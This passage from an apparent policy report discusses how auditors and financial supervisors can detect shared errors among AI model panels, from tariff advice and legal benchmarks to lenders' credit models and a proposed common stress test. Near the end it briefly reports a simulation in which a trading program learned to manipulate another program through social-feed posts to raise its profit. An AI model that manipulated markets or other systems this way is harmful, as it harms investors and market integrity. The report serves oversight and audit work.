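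The models' agreement is also weak evidence that they share an origin, because the question almost dictates the answer. In one widely shared prompt, which af78 quotes in a forum comment, the user asked for "an easy way" to calculate tariffs that would put the US on an even footing "when it comes to trade deficit", with a minimum of 10%. If the United States has $100 billion of imports and a $60 billion deficit, it would have to cut imports by 60% to close the deficit only by importing less, and 60% is also the formula's ratio. Five economics students might well produce the same formula. The 10% minimum came from the users, who wrote their prompts after the announcement.

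An auditor could separate the two explanations by rewording the question. A neutral version would ask how a country should set its tariffs, without mentioning deficits, an easy method or a minimum. The auditor would put both versions to the models and to students working without AI. If the students also give the formula in answer to the original question, the wording explains most of the agreement. If the models still give it in answer to the neutral one and the students don't, a shared text or teacher becomes more likely. The auditor would need models trained before April 2025, since the training data of later models may include accounts of the episode.

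The episode does show how a leading question can produce useless agreement. The economists Corinth and Veuger wrote that the formula "does not make economic sense", according to Fortune's *Trump's tariff formula was rigged to get inflated rates* (2025). An official who asked four chatbots and counted the matching formulas would have felt reassured. But the chatbots' full replies contained warnings. ChatGPT wrote that the method "ignores the intricate dynamics of international trade", as Futurism's *Trump Tariffs Show Signs of Being Written by AI* reports, and Grok warned of retaliation and higher prices. A program that compares only the panel members' recommendations would miss these warnings, which were the most useful part of their agreement.

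### Facts, forecasts and values in one answer

Suppose the official's panel unanimously advises, "Adopt the rule. It is compatible with the treaty, it will cut imports by about 8%, and protecting domestic growers is worth a small rise in prices." This advice contains three claims, and only some of them can have an answer key.

| Claim | Type | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is compatible with the treaty | Law and fact | The treaty, settled rulings and the opinions of lawyers who haven't seen the panel's answer |
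| It will cut imports by about 8% | Forecast | Trade statistics a year later, if the ministry adopts the rule |
| Protecting growers is worth higher prices | Value judgement | Nothing that would settle it |

Auditors may never be able to check even the forecast. If the ministry rejects the rule, nobody will find out what the rule would have done. If the ministry adopts it and imports fall by 8%, the cause may be a poor harvest abroad. Advice can also prevent its own forecast from coming true, as when a panel warns of a shortage and the ministry builds up stocks.

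The auditor should therefore divide a sample of the panel's past advice into separate claims before grading any, and report how many can be checked against a known answer. If only 6 of the 20 claims in a typical memo can be checked, a good score on those 6 does not guarantee that the other 14 are correct.

### Grading forecasts

To get enough graded forecasts, the auditor can use questions whose outcomes don't depend on the ministry's decision, such as whether a trading partner will raise a tariff by June. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) did this with 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every event. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models'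 errors was 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes.

That figure can overstate how much the models share mistakes, because chance outcomes affect every forecaster's error in the same way. If two people who have never met forecast coin tosses, and each correctly gives heads a 50% chance every time, their errors are identical on every toss. The correlation is therefore 1, although neither has made a mistake. If each person's forecasts varied at random by about 10 percentage points, the correlation would still be 0.96. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research on crowds. A fairer comparison would use people's forecasts on the same 568 questions.

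An auditor can remove much of the luck by comparing each model's forecast with a good human forecast made at the same time. If a human crowd gave an event a 30% chance and two models gave it 55% and 60%, the models differ from the crowd by 25 and 30 points, whatever happens later. Models whose differences from the crowd rise and fall together across many questions have something in common besides luck.

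Spiro's data contain clearer evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by an average of 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. The correlation doesn't capture this because it measures only how errors vary around each model's own average. Averaging the three forecasts wouldn't help much, since the result would still be 11 points too high.

The models were also less accurate than the Metaculus community. Their Brier scores (the average squared error, so lower is better) ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the community. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models may have had an unfair advantage, because they made their forecasts in 2025 and could have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three models had answered confidently and correctly, and the correlation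 barely changed, at 0.78. But this filter also removes easy questions, so the models' scores on the remaining questions probably understate their ability.

Developers have since replaced these models. Their successors may forecast better without being more independent, since two studies, one by Kim, Garg and colleagues and one by Goel and colleagues, found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. In the more recent trading test in *Unanimously Bullish*, the models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. An auditor should test the current panel on events that occur after the latest training cut-off, and record each forecast with its date before the outcome is known.

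Human experts are less likely to catch the models' errors if they copy the models' answers. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters had begun to do this, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than their general movement towards the truth would explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, so this is weak evidence that forecasters were not copying models. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect such an effect reliably, but the paper's margin of error implies about 1,300.

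Experts who never consult a model may still share its biases. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, people and models tended to overestimate most on the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training texts. That is plausible, but the correlation rests on five subject areas and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. On questions resolved after the release, the correlation was −0.28, and the change could easily be due to chance. The auditor can test whether the official's own advisers share the models' biases by having them forecast the same events without AI.

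### Grading law and facts

Legal questions have firmer answers, and an auditor could build a benchmark for another country like the one for Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026). Law students and legal staff supplied its 1,042 questions, and specialists reviewed them. Fifteen models answered the questions without web search. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

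When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure would be too high if it included questions that only one model missed, on which agreement is automatic. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, less than the best model alone. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. As with Kohli's panel, it would therefore help a user who had to choose a model without knowing which were good. The vote included several weak models, and a panel of the best four might do better.

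All 15 models missed five questions, but none is a clear case of a shared false belief. Two had "both" or "none of the above" as the correct answer, which models tend to avoid. One was about a document the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one was on a point legal scholars dispute. An auditor who counted these as five shared misconceptions would have blamed the panel for faults in the test.

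Models of similar ability tended to agree more than models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of this agreement follows from accuracy alone, since two models that are right on 87% and 90% of questions must agree on at least 77% of them. Goel and colleagues' CAPA score, which corrects for accuracy, would show whether the models agree more than their accuracy explains.

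Multiple-choice results also overstate how reliable written advice will be. Manrique and colleagues compared the models' written answers with experts' answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model scored above 0.451 for correctness. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were right, and the rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist.

The auditor can check citations even when a question has no agreed answer. A clerk can look up whether article 14(3) of a treaty exists and whether it concerns import rules, even if lawyers disagree about what it means. If three models on the panel cite the same non-existent article, the auditor has found a shared error and a specific phrase to look for in their sources. If the models can search the web, the auditor should repeat the test with and without search, because they may have taken the citation from the same page.

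### Using contradictions when there is no answer key

An auditor can prove that two members share some errors without knowing any of the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

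Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. The rate of false agreement is then 10%. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The auditor can count these 6 contradictions without an answer key, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the auditor cannot distinguish from agreement on the truth without an answer key.

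For the official's panel, a pair might be "The treaty gives importers at least 60 days to object" and "The treaty gives importers fewer than 60 days to object". The auditor should ask about each claim in a separate conversation, so that a member can't adjust one answer to fit the other. The wording also needs care, because if the treaty sets no deadline, both claims could be false and the method would no longer guarantee an error. The pair "The rule will raise prices" and "The rule will lower prices" has the same flaw, because prices might not change.

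Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on pairs made from four datasets, including simple factual statements and film reviews. Based on the models' yes-or-no answers, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of that came from the models' tendency to answer yes to almost anything, and after the researchers corrected for it, the floor accounted for 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what both models in a typical pair accepted was false, but only 2% to 11% could be proved false from the floor alone.

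A low floor therefore doesn't prove that a panel is safe. If all five members have learned that the deadline is 90 days when it is 45, they will all accept "at least 60 days" and reject "fewer than 60 days". None contradicts itself, so the floor is zero. The more consistent a model is, the less this test can reveal about its errors. The floor is useful mainly for rejecting a panel. If two members accept both claims in 6% of pairs, they share errors on at least 6% of the false claims, whichever claim in each pair is true.

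Mixing model families still barely reduced false agreement when Gorbett and colleagues excluded two of the five families. Each of those two contained only one model, and both models were less accurate than average, which could have made mixed pairs look worse. Without them, mixing families made no difference with one type of classifier and lowered false agreement by about one percentage point with the other. That reduction was no longer statistically significant when the models in each pair were of similar size.

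If a lawyer has time to review only some of the claims that two models on the panel both accept, the auditor can use the models' internal activity to choose which ones. Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by how close the less certain of two classifiers was to rejecting them. Of the most doubtful 10%, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. The method requires some labelled claims to train the classifiers and access to the models' weights, so it won't work on a panel of closed models.

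### Testing for framing and missing options

The auditor has no answer key for whether growers matter more than shoppers, but can test whether the panel's preference depends on how the official words the question. One version might be "Should the ministry adopt the rule to protect domestic growers?" and another "Should the ministry reject the rule to keep food prices down?" If all five members say yes to both, they have recommended adopting and rejecting the same rule, and the official's wording determined their unanimous answer each time.

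The auditor can then ask each member to answer under stated priorities, for example "if low prices matter most" and "if domestic supply matters most". Agreement under a stated priority is mostly agreement about facts and forecasts, which the auditor can check. The minister is still responsible for choosing the priority. Leam (2026) makes a similar point in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* about how officials use models to read documents. Turobov and Coyle, two Cambridge researchers, ran 63 United Nations texts through four methods and found no technical criterion for choosing a method, so people have to decide which to use.

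Members can also agree because they all overlook the same option. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models from different developers often gave very similar answers to questions with no single right answer. When asked for a metaphor about time, for instance, most models called it either a river or a weaver. Five models that tend towards the same few ideas may well suggest the same three policies, although policy questions differ from requests for metaphors.

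To look for options the panel leaves out, the auditor first has people list options from parliamentary debates, other countries' laws and submissions from groups on each side. The auditor then asks each model an open question several times and records which options it mentions. Finally, the auditor asks each model directly about every option on the list. The results below are invented.

| Option | Members that suggested it | Members that called it workable when asked |
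|---|---|---|
| Stricter border inspections | 5 | 5 |
| Labels showing the country of origin | 5 | 4 |
| A limit on import volumes | 3 | 3 |
| Payments to domestic growers | 0 | 4 |
| No new rule | 0 | 3 |

None of the panel's open answers mentioned payments to growers, although four members described them as workable in other answers. An official who read only the open answers might wrongly conclude that the panel had considered payments and rejected them. Before attributing the omission to a shared origin, the auditor should put the open question to several trade advisers. If they don't mention payments either, the question may have steered everyone towards restrictions.

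Summaries can also lose options, as happened in Canada's consultation. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist compared the government's summary of the 32 expert reports with the reports themselves. He writes that some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. The summary presented trust as a goal everyone agreed on. Yet ISED had said that human reviewers ensured "comprehensive representation of all perspectives".

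Geist noticed the difference after asking ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the same reports, including the areas of disagreement. ChatGPT could find disagreements when asked, so the models' origins probably don't explain why the summary left them out. The prompts, the list of themes or the officials who edited the text are more likely causes. An auditor could test this by running the department's four models on the reports twice, once with the original instructions and once with an added request to list disagreements. Unlike most policy advice, a summary can be checked, because people can read the 32 reports and list the positions in them.

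### When agreement reflects good evidence

Models also agree because they are right. All 15 models answered 95 of the 305 Colombian multiple-choice questions correctly, and that agreement can be explained without a common teacher. In the tariff episode, the chatbots' warnings matched the economists' criticism. An auditor who treated all agreement as suspect would advise officials to ignore some of the panel's best answers.

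An auditor can test whether agreement comes from the evidence by changing the evidence. Suppose all five members have read the treaty and say that importers have 60 days to object. The auditor gives them a private copy in which the deadline is 45 days and asks again, telling them to rely on the document. Members that use the text should now answer 45. If all five still answer 60, they are drawing on something they learned in training, and their agreement is little evidence of the treaty's terms. The auditor should also try a copy with the clause removed, where the members should answer that the document gives no deadline.

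A shared source does no harm if it is correct. Five members that all depend completely on the official treaty text can still give sound advice. For a factual claim, checking the source may be easier than proving that the members are independent. If all five base their answer on article 14(3), for example, the official can read that article.

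## Auditing AI risk services in finance

The official with the import rule needs to know whether a ministry could be misled by several models at once. A financial supervisor, the public body that oversees banks, insurers and investment firms, also has to check whether the same model could mislead many firms. These firms use AI to judge whether a borrower will repay, what to charge for insurance, and when to sell an investment or hedge it (buy protection against a fall in its price). If their models have a common origin, many firms may lend to the same bad borrowers or sell the same bonds on the same day.

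In finance, agreement can do harm even when the models are right, unlike in the case of the official whose models all read the treaty correctly. If ten funds' models all correctly advise selling a bond, the funds may find too few buyers, and the price can fall much further than the bad news justified.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large insurer whose sales staff send in about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary view of a client. The insurer now uses a single AI system, not a panel, to draft each view in about 45 seconds, and an underwriter reviews the draft. The FSB also notes that smaller lenders in some countries develop credit-scoring tools with AI suppliers, so one supplier's model could influence several lenders' decisions.

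### Ten lenders with one blind spot

Suppose 1,000 people who will not repay a loan each apply to the same ten lenders, and each lender's model wrongly accepts 5% of them. In one case, the models' errors are independent. In the other, ten of the applicants own flats with an unusual lease clause, and every model misinterprets it because they were all trained on the same text about leases. Each model accepts those ten applicants and about 4% of the other 990, so its overall error rate is still about 5%.

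| Lenders that accept the applicant | Applicants, if errors are independent | Applicants, if there is a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 599 | 655 |
| One | 315 | 276 |
| Two to nine | 86 | 59 |
| All ten | 0 | 10 |

Each lender can expect to accept 50 bad borrowers whether the models' errors are independent or have a common cause, so an audit of one lender's error rate can't distinguish the two cases. A common cause also makes a second model inside one firm less useful than it seems. If a lender ran two of these models and rejected anyone whom either rejected, it would accept 2 or 3 of the 1,000 applicants if errors were independent, but about 12 if they had a common cause.

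The common cause does the most damage when the mix of borrowers changes. If owners of these flats come to make up 100 of the next 1,000 bad applicants, every lender's error rate rises from 5% to 13.6% at the same time. If only one lender's model misread the clause, the other nine could keep lending normally.

Adding an eleventh lender with the same blind spot would not help. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove this more generally for large groups of AI agents built on one model. The shared model sets a minimum for the group's average loss in the worst cases, and that minimum remains however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, describe their numbers as illustrative, so the result doesn't show how large the minimum is in any real market.

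The table also shows an advantage of similar models. When errors are independent, 401 of the bad applicants find at least one lender, compared with 345 when errors have a common cause, because ten separate models give a bad borrower ten separate chances. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues more broadly that monoculture in lending, hiring and other fields is less of a problem than critics suppose. But the objections it examines concern people whom every system excludes, people's ability to respond to or game the system, and the loss of varied information, while a supervisor mainly worries about many lenders losing money at once.

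### Experiments with AI traders

Herding means following other investors' trades instead of one's own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their private information and herded less than people do. But instructions that explicitly guided them towards maximising profit could induce them to herd, since other traders' choices can carry useful information.

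Firms may still act alike even when their models herd less. Ten copies of a model that ignore what other traders do will still make the same trade if they all receive the same news, because none has private information. In the trading test in *Unanimously Bullish*, the error correlation of 0.96 implies that any two models made the same call about 98% of the time, if each call was simply up or down.

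Experiments with whole markets have had mixed results. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had language models trade an asset whose underlying value the models knew. When people trade in this kind of experiment, they often produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept the price near the underlying value, but their strategies varied less than people's. Real traders don't know an asset's true value, so a market of similar models could settle on a wrong price. *Machine Spirits* (2026), by contrast, concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market with AI traders will produce a bubble.

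The review *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation with up to 1,000 AI investors in which optimistic beliefs spread and became self-fulfilling bubbles. In another simulation, similar prompts led to correlated trading. In a third experiment, models copied analysts' ratings when the ratings were in their input. Firms with unrelated models could therefore still trade alike if they all subscribe to the same analyst, because their models would share an input rather than an origin.

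People often avoid a crowded trade because they can earn more by choosing a different one. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rules rewarded different ones, whereas people spread out. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the models' choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's institutions. Rising prices can lead buyers to make different choices, but falling prices may not have the same effect on sellers if each firm's rules require it to sell more as its losses grow.

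*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven models in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding. In a bank run, each depositor may have good reason to withdraw once others do, even if the bank was sound to begin with. Coordination failed across the models, and changes to the rules helped some models far more than others, which a test of one model would not have revealed.

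All these results come from laboratories and simulations. They show that AI traders can act alike, but not how often they do so when trading with real money alongside people and older trading software.

### Models built from the same data

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, measured how closely errors match when models share data, inputs or a parent model. None of their experiments used a lender's credit model, but in the closest one, six models learned to predict California house values from the same 16,512 records. On 4,128 further records, every pair of models had positively correlated errors. The correlation was strong (above 0.7, by the paper's definition) among three of the more flexible methods. Two small neural networks also made errors similar to each other's and to those of a simple linear formula.

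They then built eight versions of one model, each missing a different input. All eight made moderately or strongly correlated errors. The four most alike lacked the age of the housing, the number of rooms, the population or the number of households, but all four still had the best predictors, location and income. Ten lenders might each add their own data, but if their models rely mostly on income and the same credit-bureau record, they will probably make much the same mistakes. An auditor should ask which inputs matter most, as well as which ones differ.

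In a third experiment, eight language models learned to classify financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Correlated errors were more widespread among them than among models trained to classify images. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language models' similar architecture, but the models' pretraining data may also have included many of the same texts, and some news items are ambiguous for any reader.

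That last problem affects the house-price result too. If a house sold cheaply because the owner was in a hurry, and no record mentions it, every good model will overestimate the price by a similar amount. As with Spiro's forecasting questions, part of the measured correlation therefore comes from information that no model had, and changing models would not remove it.

Li and colleagues trained the same set of parent models further on several tasks and found that a parent that did well on one task tended to do well on similar ones. A weak parent can therefore make many products weak. But the experiment compared average error rates on different tasks, not mistakes on the same cases, so it doesn't show that two lenders whose models have the same parent will misjudge the same borrower.

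### Evidence from real markets

Evidence is thinnest on the question supervisors most need answered, which is whether correlated behaviour by AI systems affects markets. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found little empirical evidence of such an effect and identified no market event traced to a shared language model.

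ChatGPT outages provide the closest thing to a natural experiment. In a working paper cited by the FSB, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) found that outages were associated with changes in trading volume, how much returns varied, and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT for its absence to affect trading, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT leads them to make the same mistakes.

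Researchers could look for such effects with a standard measure of herding developed by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny. Suppose that 55% of funds' trades across all shares in a quarter are purchases, but 80% of the funds that trade one share are buying it. The herding score for that share is the difference of 25 percentage points minus the difference expected by chance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had applied this measure to live trading by AI agents. A high score wouldn't reveal the cause, since funds may buy the same share because they use the same model, react to the same news or copy one another, so a researcher would also need to know which model each fund used.

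### What supervisors can already demand

Supervisors know little about which models firms have in common. When the FSB surveyed its members in early 2025, most of those that replied collected data on AI use, but only a few collected anything on whether AI makes firms act alike. Fewer than half gathered data every year, and none gathered it more often than that.

According to the FSB, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that outside companies had implemented 33% of British financial firms' uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named, up from 18%. These figures may understate concentration, because different suppliers can sell products built on the same base model.

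The rules that let supervisors demand more were mostly written for other purposes.

| Rules | What they reach | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 | Contracts for technology services, and subcontractors behind important services | A base model that a firm downloads without a contract; training texts |
| UK regime for critical third parties, with rules in force since January 2025 | Suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten financial stability | Other suppliers; training texts |
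| US model-risk guidance of 2011, known as SR 11-7 | All of a bank's models, including purchased ones, and data or methods they have in common | Data or methods that a bank shares with other banks |

Under DORA, financial firms keep a register of their technology contracts, and supervisors can combine these registers to see which firms depend on which suppliers. In November 2025 the EU's supervisory authorities used them to designate the first 19 critical providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. European supervisors can examine these providers directly. But the registers are organised by contract and supplier, so they could list two lenders under different suppliers without showing that both suppliers adapted the same open-weight model.

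DORA and the British regime focus mainly on keeping services running, but a credit model could misread the same lease for ten lenders without causing a reportable outage. The American guidance is better suited to this problem because under it a bank should consider whether common data, assumptions or methods could make several of its models fail together. However, it applies to each bank separately, and auditors should check how far the version now in force covers language models.

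The FSB's 2025 report comes closest to addressing shared origins. It suggests that authorities count how many firms use each popular pre-trained model and each source of training data. According to the report, contracts are a poor way to find this out because firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, and some describe a supplier's model as "internally developed" once they have modified it. The count is only a suggestion, though, and a firm can't report a parent model or training source that its supplier has kept secret.

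In its 2026 consultation, the FSB warned that common models, datasets or infrastructure could make firms behave alike and worsen a crisis. It added that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry body, replied that authorities should not turn the FSB's practices into prescriptive rules. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version, published on October 15, contains 12 voluntary practices. Under one of them, firms should consider concentration in their supply chains. A firm can only partly follow that advice, because it can't see which suppliers its competitors use.

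### A test with the same portfolio for every firm

Only a supervisor can compare the systems of competing firms. The Financial Stability Board reported in 2025 that neither a direct measure of how AI models interact nor stress-test results were available. The test proposed below is meant to fill that gap, and a supervisor should try it on a small scale first.

The supervisor collects 2,000 old loan files with known outcomes, removes names and dates, and sends them to ten lenders. Each lender processes the files as it would real applications, with its usual prompt and data feeds, and returns the model's estimate and its own final decision. Comparing the two shows how often staff catch the model's mistakes. The outcomes should be more recent than the models' training texts. Old files leave out people whom every lender rejected, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The supervisor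 should therefore add invented files with a definite flaw, such as the lease clause.

For each file, the supervisor counts the lenders that made the same mistake and compares that count with the number expected from the file's difficulty. The supervisor can measure difficulty independently of the lenders' models by using experienced underwriters and a simple scoring formula. The supervisor also weights the results by market share, because a mistake common to the three largest lenders may matter more than one common to seven small ones. Finally, the lenders declare their base models, main suppliers and most important inputs. If the mistakes cluster among lenders with the same base model, the supervisor can examine that model next.

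A second part of the test compares the actions that the systems recommend. Suppose ten funds each hold £1 billion of a bond whose price falls by 8% in a morning. Buyers can normally absorb £3 billion of sales a day. If three funds' systems advise selling £600 million each, three advise buying £300 million each and four advise waiting, the net sale is £900 million. If all ten advise selling £600 million, the total is £6 billion, twice what the market can absorb. Each fund's own auditor would see only a £600 million sale, a fifth of the market's capacity, and could reasonably approve it. The supervisor can then lower the price to reflect the combined sales and ask every system again, to see whether the selling slows down or speeds up.

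Existing exercises contain most of the necessary parts.

| Exercise | Portfolio | What the supervisor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bank stress test | Each bank's own | Losses and capital in one economic scenario |
| EU benchmarking of banks' internal models | The same for every bank | Estimates of risk and required capital |
| Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in 2024 | Each firm's own | Firms' actions in one market shock, and their combined effect |
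| Proposed test | The same for every firm | Mistakes, recommended actions and base models |

In an ordinary stress test, two banks may report different losses because they hold different loans, even if they use the same model. The EU's benchmarking exercise removes that difference, but its main purpose is to find banks whose estimates differ markedly from the others', especially if they are too low. The proposed test would also look for estimates that agree but are wrong.

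Running 2,000 files through ten systems means 20,000 assessments, which is easy for a computer but a lot of work for loan officers. The supervisor could have staff review a random 200 files at each lender, and could test a supplier's system once if several small lenders use it unaltered. Assembling reliable files would probably cost more than running them. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on a programme in which firms test AI under live conditions, and a similar programme might suit a trial.

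Firms should send their answers only to the supervisor, which should give each firm its own mistakes and anonymous totals. If the supervisor published a common weakness before firms had fixed it, fraudsters would learn which false application ten lenders will accept. Traders could also exploit such a weakness. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled posts on a social feed, learned to use them to manipulate another program that traded on market sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%. A supplier that hosts several firms' models could see the test files and train on them, so the supervisor should use new files each year and forbid suppliers to keep them.

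A standard test could also make the models more alike. If lenders know the files and the pass mark, they may all adjust their models to the same examples or buy the same product that scored well. Article 78 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, which covers the benchmarking exercise, requires supervisors to ensure that their corrective actions do not lead to standardised or preferred methods, or cause herd behaviour. A supervisor could apply the same principle here by telling each lender which cases it got wrong, but not which model got them right.

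Ordering some lenders to use a different model may be expensive. Suppose the only separate model available wrongly accepts 7% of bad borrowers of every kind. A lender that switched to it would accept 70 of every 1,000 bad borrowers instead of 50 in an ordinary year, but it would avoid the jump to 136 when owners of the unusual flats apply in large numbers. Having a lawyer read the leases would be cheaper, now that the test has revealed the problem, but would not protect against the next blind spot the models share.
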